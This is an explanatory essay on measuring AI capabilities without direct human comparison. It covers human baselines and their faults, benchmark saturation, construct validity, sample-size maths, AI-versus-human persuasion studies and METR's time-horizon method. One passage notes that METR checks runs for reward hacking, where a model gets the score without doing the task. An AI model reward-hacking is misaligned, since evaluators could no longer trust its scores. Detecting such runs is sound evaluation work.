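# Evaluating AI capabilities without direct human comparison: aggregate tracking and head-to-head benchmarking

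## Why comparing AI with people breaks down, and the two ways to proceed

Capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do. Most evaluations use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems with known answers or photographs with questions about them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, note that a score of 60% alone doesn't tell a reader how much to worry. The usual remedy is a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same benchmark. Claims that a model is "expert-level" or "superhuman" should rest on such a baseline, though not all do.

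For many of the most important tasks, researchers can no longer get a useful human baseline, and for some tasks none could exist. They can then proceed in two ways. In aggregate tracking, they infer a system's capability from the pattern of its results across many tests and over time. In head-to-head benchmarking, they give two AIs, or an AI and a person, the same tasks under the same conditions and compare the results.

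### What a fair comparison needs

The model and the people need the same tasks, instructions, tools, time and scoring, and researchers have to describe the group the people come from. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. McCaslin and colleagues mostly want experts, because the worry in their field is that a model could stand in for one. They also want evaluators to report how they recruited the experts, how long the experts had and what they earned for doing well, since hurried or bored people score lower and make the model look better by comparison. Either group is defensible, but a model can beat the general public and lose to specialists, so "human level" has no definite meaning unless researchers specify the comparison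 group.

Small details of procedure can decide the result of a comparison between AI and people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed people 960 pictures with a question about each. They varied whether the picture stayed up for 80 milliseconds or as long as the viewer liked, and whether the question came before or after it. Accuracy ranged from 66.9% for people who saw the picture briefly and then read the question to 81.0% for people who read the question first and had unlimited viewing time. Researchers could have published either figure as the human baseline. Of the 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the lower figure and only 6 beat the higher one.

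Comparisons can also be unfair to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points to studies in which people got instructions and practice trials while the models got neither. It borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (behavior on one occasion under one set of constraints). A model may fail a test of something it can do because it cannot produce the required answer format.

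A benchmark's official answers may also differ from the ones most people would give. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of ten benchmarks of common sense and social reasoning and gave them to 240 people. On average, only 63.5% of participants agreed with the official answer, and on more than a quarter of the items most participants disagreed with it. A model that scores higher than people on such items may only be better at predicting the answers the benchmark's makers chose.

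### Where the comparison fails

Care and money can fix faults like these. The harder cases are those in which there is no workable comparison to fix.

Timing people on long tasks costs too much. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, rates AI systems by their time horizon, a measure based on how long human programmers take to do the same tasks. It pays those programmers at least $50 an hour. At that rate, Timothy B. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to quit their jobs to take part, and a single person's attempt would still be a weak baseline.

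On some tests, hardly anyone is qualified to serve as the human comparison. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days. A representative sample of adults would score about zero, and testing specialists instead would require different ones for almost every problem.

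Legal limits can also prevent a comparison with people. McCaslin and colleagues accept legal and safety limits as good reasons to leave out a human baseline, and give the example of synthesizing prohibited substances.

There are also tasks that no person has ever done, so there is no human time or success rate to compare with an AI's result. For example, a model from the AI company OpenAI resolved the unit distance conjecture, an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in an 18-page proof. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a later project rewrote the proof in 1.2 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

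At the opposite extreme, the contest still takes place, but its result is known in advance. Lewis (2026) observes in *General capability* that the best chess engines will never lose to a human player, however many games they play. If an engine wins every game this year and next, we can't tell from its record whether it improved.

Finally, people may refuse to work without AI. To measure uplift (the change in people's output or speed from using AI), researchers need a control group that works without it, and programmers have become reluctant to join one.

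A bigger budget helps with long tasks and, up to a point, with scarce experts. It does nothing for the other cases.

### The two approaches in use

Aggregate tracking measures a model without pitting it directly against an opponent. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports index scores of 166 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The conclusion doesn't have to depend on any single test, and the models don't all need to have taken the same tests.

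Head-to-head benchmarking can still include people when the tasks are short. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who found that GPT-6 Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. A claim of equal conditions depends on details such as the harness, the software that feeds a model its tasks and carries out its actions. A footnote says OpenAI ran the model in its own harness, with two settings changed to match real use.

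When people can't serve as opponents, AI systems can be compared with each other. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems the same ten problems and 24 hours each in October, with no human help. Thirty experts then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses GPT-6 Astra, did best, solving nine problems. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven, and a system built on an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) solved none. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, so comparing their scores is partly a comparison of budgets.

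Epoch AI also fixed the budget in its benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős*, which consists of 68 of Erdős's problems that no human or machine had solved as of August 2026. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that a computer could verify. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. In looser trials with more money and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five, at a cost of over $220,000 across all attempts, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Adamczewski and Bloom built the test because earlier announcements of AI solving open problems did not amount to a systematic study. Their design removes the human baseline and keeps conditions equal, though the result depends on the budget.

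### Saturation

Benchmarks saturate over time, meaning that the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, saturated in fourteen months.

Tier 4 began as 50 problems. Most came from mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each did a few weeks of research in their own field and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. The best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch AI suggested on its sample page at the time that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in Epoch AI's comparison of several models, *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.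 In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The rise in scores is very large, but the earliest and latest scores come from somewhat different tests. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text per problem because they kept running out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a revision in June 2026 then corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, two of them public. A model cannot reliably earn a point on a problem whose answer key is wrong, so part of the later gain may come from the corrections.

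With 41 private problems, each is worth 2.4 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means it got 40 right, so even a much better model could beat it by only one problem. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.8% and 量子位 lists it at 90.2%, a difference of one problem.

The highest achievable score can also be below 100%. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark from 2020, contain errors, so the highest score a model can legitimately get is about 93%. Timothy B. Lee notes that leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and that AI companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores. A test can also be too hard to rank models. The four models that scored zero on the Erdős problems surely differ in mathematical ability, but that test cannot show which is better.

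### Construct validity

A benchmark can clearly distinguish between models and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers study traits, such as personality, that they cannot measure directly. A machine's "mathematical reasoning" cannot be measured directly either.

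*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The link between task and phenomenon is often the weak one. The paper's example is AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a good score does not predict how well a model handles more awkward ones. Tier 4 had a related weakness, because an automatic check of the final answer would give a correct answer the same credit whatever method produced it. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close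 to his own.

Of the 445 benchmark articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure (construct validity), and 32.4% compared results with a human baseline. Evidence of validity can be statistical, showing that scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities (convergent validity) but not with scores on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity).

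Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues for using many benchmarks at once because each mathematics test has its own errors, which should average out over enough tests. This is a good part of the case for aggregate tracking. However, averaging does not remove a fault that all the tests share. Kearns also finds that when standard methods extract a common factor from many scores, that factor tends to be a proxy for model size.

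### What the numbers permit

Even if the test is valid, it matters what type of scale the scores form. An ordinal scale gives only their order. On an interval scale, equal differences in score also represent equal differences in what the test measures. A ratio scale adds a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful.

Celsius is an interval scale. Going from 1° to 2° is the same amount of warming as going from 2° to 3°, but 2° is not twice as hot as 1°, because Celsius puts its zero at the freezing point of water. Ratios do hold on the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero.

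School exam scores are harder to interpret. If one pupil gets 6 marks out of 10 and another gets 4, the first has 50% more marks, but we wouldn't conclude that they are 50% better at mathematics. Nor, if a third pupil gets 3, does it follow that the gap in ability between 6 and 4 is twice the gap between 4 and 3. The exam is a ratio scale for marks but only an ordinal scale for ability. Lewis, who gives these examples, argues that AI benchmark scores are also only ordinal measures of ability. The Tier 4 scores are strong evidence that the models of September 2026 are better at hard mathematics than those of July 2025, but not that they are twenty times better. Nor can the scores by themselves settle whether progress sped up, which would require an interval scale.

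The standard attempt to build one uses the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the gap between a test-taker's ability and a task's difficulty into a chance of success:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and ability and difficulty share the same arbitrary unit.

| Ability minus difficulty | Working | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
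| 0 | 1 / (1 + 1) | 50% |
| 1 | 1 / (1 + 0.368) | 73% |
| 2 | 1 / (1 + 0.135) | 88% |

The curve below zero mirrors the curve above it, so a gap of −1 gives 27%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, but above zero it adds fewer and fewer percentage points: 23 from a gap of 0 to 1, 15 from 1 to 2, and about 1 from 4 to 5. A model that improves at a steady rate will therefore seem to stall as it nears the top of a benchmark. At exactly 100% or 0%, the formula gives no finite gap, so it can't give one for the unbeaten chess engines or the four zeros on the Erdős problems.

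Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, uses the curve to estimate abilities and difficulties together from a table of who scored what on which test. Many versions also multiply the gap between ability and difficulty by a number for each test, called its discrimination, which sets how sharply the score rises with ability near the test's difficulty. With a discrimination of 2, a gap of 1 gives an expected score of 88%.

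The formula produces the even spacing that makes the result look like an interval scale. Lewis points out that other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores just as well, though each would space the models a little differently. Lewis considers the choice of curve a minor problem for the broad picture. The larger problem is the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

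## An audit of published human baselines

Claims that a model has reached human level often rest on one published human baseline. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, examined how researchers produce these baselines. They drew on earlier writing about AI evaluation and on measurement theory, the study of when a number can represent a quantity. From these they developed a checklist of recommendations for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They then applied it to 115 baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI.

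*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, including Wei, 2026) summarizes the faults that such reviews found. Samples are small or consist of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answer different sets of questions, and scores come without any measure of uncertainty.

### What the reports leave out

Kang and colleagues, whose experiment with 960 pictures showed how much viewing conditions matter, also counted how often benchmark papers describe those conditions. They read the 101 papers behind the picture-question benchmarks in the VLMEvalKit testing toolkit. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people behind it. Only one paper stated a time limit for its participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

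Missing details make the scores hard to reproduce, though they don't prove that the original studies were careless, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. For Winoground, a test of matching captions to pictures, the published human score was 89.5%, and people in the new study reached 87.5% under the most favorable conditions. For V\*, which asks about small details in large photographs, the published score was 98.95% and the new one was 60.6%. The new study used a sample of the items and showed them at a fixed size, so some details may have been too small to see. Both scores could be right if people in the original study were able to look more closely at the photographs.

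Medicine has similar gaps. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* reviewed 31 studies and found that 12 had no expert comparison and 35% had inadequate samples. Blinding was absent in 24 of the studies, so enthusiasm about a new technology could have affected the judgments.

### What a sound baseline requires

McCaslin and colleagues built much of the Wei review's advice into their reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. They want researchers to calculate beforehand how many participants they need, and to disclose anything about recruitment that could skew the sample, such as drawing every expert from one research group. Participants may need an interface designed for people, because most capability tests were built for models. Researchers should also say if they shortened the test to save money, and report the uncertainty of both the human and model scores.

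Kang and colleagues add that people and models need the same answer options. When they restored the original two to five options on questions they had cut to two, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, which is larger than most of the gaps researchers want to measure.

A newer difficulty is keeping AI assistance out of human baselines. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills relevant to biosecurity, the researchers told participating biologists not to use AI, then checked screenshots from the freelancing platform Upwork and compared the submissions with AI answers. The 420 fact-checkers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) could use AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. Their scores therefore reflect some AI help and would probably understate a model's lead over people working alone.

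### How many people it takes

Suppose a model scores 85% on a test and experts average 80%. How many experts must take the test before researchers can be reasonably confident that the gap is real?

The usual standard allows a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. This chance is called the study's power. For a simple comparison of an average with a fixed score, the number of people is approximately:

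people needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread ÷ gap)²

The two constants come from the normal curve, with 1.96 corresponding to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The spread is the standard deviation of people's scores, roughly how far a typical person falls from the average. The formula assumes that everybody takes the same complete test, that the participants are a random sample of the relevant experts, and that repeated runs have measured the model's score precisely.

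The spread of scores is the hardest figure to know in advance. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study of how people understand explanations of AI decisions, used 17.3 percentage points, based on the assumption that scores would lie evenly between 35% and 95%. The calculation is then 7.84 × (17.3 ÷ 5)², which gives 94 people.

If the spread in scores is only 10 points, 32 people are enough. If each person answers just one question, the spread rises to 40 points and the study needs about 500 people. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of people needed, so telling 80% from 82.5% would take 376 people under the original assumption.

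The cost depends mostly on who takes the test and how long it lasts. The crowd workers in *ScrapeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents respect legal limits on copying data from websites, cost $12 each, including platform fees, for 20 to 40 minutes of work. The biologists in *ABC-Bench* got $200 per finished task, with a five-hour limit. For programmers, the table uses $50 an hour, the minimum METR pays for its timed baselines.

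| Participants and test | Cost per person | Cost for 94 people |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, 20–40 minutes (*ScrapeBench*) | $12 | $1,128 |
| Biologists, one task of up to five hours (*ABC-Bench*) | $200 | $18,800 |
| Programmers, a five-hour test | $250 | $23,500 |
| Programmers, one 160-hour task | $8,000 | $752,000 |

The expert figures leave out the cost of recruitment, screening and failed attempts. Even so, about $20,000 for a five-hour expert test is modest for an AI company, though not for a university group. Finding 94 suitable experts may be harder than paying them. According to the formula, a test with ten experts and the same spread of scores can reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more.

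When few experts are available, some researchers use the best human attempt instead of the average. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in choosing and interpreting experiments, drew on 24 experienced AI researchers, with at least two attempting each task. They had matching limits on time and computing power and the same AI coding assistant, and were first paid to spend between 4 and 16 hours reading up on the field. This is a demanding comparison for a model, but how demanding depends on the number of human attempts. Each additional attempt can raise the best score but never lower it, so "best human" scores may represent quite different standards on a benchmark with two attempts per task and one with five.

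### When the questions are at fault

A larger sample does not correct a wrong answer key. Ying and colleagues had people redo ten benchmarks, and their results show how such errors can be found. Eight of the benchmarks came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and two tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. Participants rated every answer option on a slider from 1 to 100. One item asked whether this remark is supportive: "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer is "unsupportive", but most participants leaned toward "supportive". The item leaves out the surrounding conversation, which might have settled the question.

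Disagreement with the key doesn't always mean the key is wrong. Only about 24 people rated each item, so the agreement rate for a single item has a standard error of around 10 points, and some items that fell just short of majority agreement might reach it with a larger group. The average of 63.5% over 300 items is much more reliable.

The ratings also point to a problem that correcting the answer key would not fix. About 58% of them fell between 20 and 80, while nearly all the official answers were at one end of the scale or the other. In a revised version of the study, covering nine benchmarks, participants often reported high confidence in their middling ratings. They thought the remark was somewhat ironic, or the act partly wrong. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a model's spread of answers with the spread among people. This makes sense for claims that a model is human-like,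 but would make little sense for research mathematics, which they leave outside their argument.

They also object to some of the tasks. Many theory-of-mind benchmarks copy the Sally-Anne test, a story in which a character looks for an object where she left it, unaware that somebody has moved it. Psychologists designed the test to detect a milestone in children's development. A language model's training data probably includes the story and its answer. The test is also only one of the 220 tasks and measures for theory of mind that an earlier review counted.

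Faults appear to be common well beyond social reasoning. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports an automated check of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, which found major faults in 25.7% of tasks and minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major faults was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%. It was 38.4% in professional work and 41.5% in medicine, where a comparison with human practitioners would matter a great deal.

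### AI against debate champions and canvassers

Persuasion can be measured without an answer key, because researchers can observe whether the listener changes their mind. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues point out in *This House Debates AI* that most earlier evidence came from single messages or weak human opponents. They staged 100 debates between an AI and 20 experienced debaters, and five raters judged each debate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) went further and measured the effect on the other person in the conversation.

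Their four experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Software matched them at random with an AI or a human, and the researchers did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
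|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | £12 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers gave the human persuaders favorable conditions. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. The best persuaders in the lower three rows of the table competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 debaters returned for coaching, where they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance, and the AI stayed about 4 points ahead. None of the 275 individuals had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

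The AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The unrestricted AI also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against 12 when restricted, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Which version is fair depends on the claim being tested. The unrestricted AI is more relevant to concerns about automated political messaging, since nobody will slow it down in practice. The restricted AI is the better guide to whether it argues more skillfully word for word.

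In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The ratio of "more than three times" is meaningful because these are sums of money, but it is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more precise, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

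This comparison was feasible because the outcome was other people's behavior, so the researchers needed no specialists to grade answers. Listeners were plentiful at about £12 an hour. A conversation typically took 10 to 14 minutes, so each expert could supply many results, and the 19 canvassers held 975 conversations in the third experiment. Few experts were needed because persuaders within a group differed by less than a percentage point, by the researchers' estimate. A wide lead can also still be measured in this kind of comparison, unlike in chess.

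Hackenburg and colleagues did not calculate their sample size in advance. They recruited as many people as time and budget allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations per human group. The margins of error were about 1.5 points, narrow enough to support the leads they found, so the lapse did no harm in this case.

The results apply to paid participants chatting with strangers by text. Rules against pasting in prepared passages and typing while waiting for a reply may also have held the humans back. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on new donations.

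### When a weaker baseline is enough

Few benchmark makers have the support of a government institute, as Hackenburg's group did. If every human baseline had to meet that group's standard, far fewer would exist, and a rough human score is often better than none.

How precise a human baseline needs to be depends on the claim it supports. Kang and colleagues note that V\* and similar benchmarks published human scores only to show that people could solve the tasks, which a handful of participants can establish. Problems arise when others reuse those scores as the threshold for "superhuman" performance. Small samples can also reveal very large gaps between humans and models. A tight budget can justify a small sample, but it doesn't justify failing to report how many people took part and under what conditions, since reporting this costs almost nothing extra.

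*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) takes the more radical position that studies of how much AI helps people shouldn't seek statistical power. It argues that regulators and designers don't currently need one unambiguous answer from these studies, and that a rich description of what happened is more useful. This argument doesn't carry over well to human baselines, because "the model outperforms experts" is a yes-or-no claim that a description of four experts at work can't support.

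Another way to save money is to reuse old results. Romero and colleagues take human scores from existing tests, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS, and ask a language model to estimate how the whole world's population would have done. They then place each question on a logarithmic scale. If the scale has base 10, a question that one person in a hundred could answer sits at level 2, and one that one in a thousand could answer sits at level 3. This costs very little and avoids treating students as representative of everyone. But the researchers could check the estimates only against groups that had taken the tests, so the estimates for everyone else are unverified.

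When a human baseline isn't feasible, McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to explain why and to offer another point of comparison. The obvious choice is the best recent model's score, but it changes with every release, while human performance is relatively stable.

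## METR's time horizon: human working time as the unit

METR's time horizon lets researchers compare AI models against a stable human baseline without hiring people again for every new model. METR times people on a set of tasks and uses their times to measure how hard the tasks are. It then gives each new AI the same tasks and estimates how the AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts that the AI will succeed half the time.

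A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. AIs are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates, counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since a team could easily split them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

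### From human times to a horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the result of each. METR hires professionals in these fields, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. They start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who would be slower than somebody who already knew the code.

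When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow person. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer, according to an estimate in a January 2026 note for METR by one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors. METR leaves out failed attempts, and if it has no successful human time for a task, a researcher estimates the task's length, sometimes with an expert's help.

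The AI makes six to eight attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate. The formula resembles the one in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Each AI has its own slope, which sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. With time counted in doublings, the formula is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × doublings))

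Here "doublings" means how many times the task's length would have to double to reach the AI's horizon. The number is negative for tasks longer than the horizon. For an AI with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the formula gives these results:

| Task length | Doublings | Working | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 1 / (1 + e^−1.2) | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 1 / (1 + 1) | 50% |
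| 16 hours | −2 | 1 / (1 + e^1.2) | 23% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing that by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 4 hours halved 2.31 times, or about 48 minutes. The 99% horizon would be a little over a minute.

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, although some work needs that reliability. The METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost none broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. For other work, even 50% is needlessly strict. Lewis gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate would be transformative.

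The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and some of those tasks can be much harder than others for the same AI. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Because of this variation, the estimate depends heavily on which tasks METR includes. METR measures this effect by drawing tasks and attempts at random from its data, fitting the curve again, and repeating this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Some tasks are closely related, so METR groups its tasks into about 80 families and gives each task in a large family less weight.

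### From 170 tasks to 228

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), using 170 tasks. They found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, more than tripling each year. METR's announcement of the same title (2025) reported that the time experts need to complete a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

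The resulting chart became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. A Google DeepMind engineer, quoted in Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph*, called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal." The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

In January 2026, METR revised the task set and moved its tests to different software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the changes:

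| | March 2025 version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Models with estimates | 33 | 14 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The additional long tasks narrowed the confidence intervals for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. The horizons of leading models, which attract the most attention, depend largely on long tasks and therefore mostly on estimated human times.

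The revision also made progress look faster. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. Starting the line in 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days. METR believes the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Part of the apparent speed-up may therefore come from the choice of tasks.

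### Claude Mythos Preview and the end of the scale

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026 it had too few of the latter. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the model could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, according to METR's Ajeya Cotra. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein urged readers to take the warnings about noise in this estimate literally.

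The result was still useful to forecasters. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought that was much too low. She didn't take the 12-hour result literally, but found it implausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after another ten months of progress.

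METR published a time horizon estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026. The estimate was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The same day, METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. None takes longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 55 hours comes from extending the curve beyond the data.

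The interval for Mythos lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6. The two models may still be distinguishable, because they were tested on the same tasks and an unusually easy selection would have helped both. This makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. But the METR author who wrote the January note sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

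### What longer tasks cost

*You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique published in April 2026, called for harder tasks, taking people between 16 hours and five days, and asked why METR, which could afford them, had not made more. METR researchers replied that money was only part of the problem. Several researcher-years had gone into the existing human times, which were still incomplete. One researcher expected the difficulty of making and timing tasks to grow exponentially with their length. Longer tasks would also be less valid, because most work that takes people 16 hours or more isn't self-contained.

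At METR's minimum of $50 an hour, having three people attempt each of 30 forty-hour tasks would cost $180,000 in wages alone. If the tasks took 160 hours each, it would cost $720,000. Some of the attempts would fail and produce no usable completion time.

A new task set can also become too easy before it is finished. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, which tests whether an AI can recreate existing software. On this test, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that Epoch AI believed would take a human engineer weeks. A METR researcher said the tasks turned out to be less representative than the existing ones, and that models seemed to have partly saturated the test during its development.

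Testing a model on existing tasks is much cheaper, though in practice it takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the testing system breaks down, some tasks need repairs, and METR has to check for reward hacking, where a model gets the score without doing the task as intended. Programs flag suspicious runs, and several people review them.

### The November 2026 update

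METR published its first large extension of the method on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assesses public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about one working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

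A working week is well above the old 16-hour limit. Estimating the lengths of the new tasks avoids the expense of timing people, but it makes the top of the scale depend even more on estimates.

Models did less well where success was hard to define. METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but the best models' ratings on this work had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

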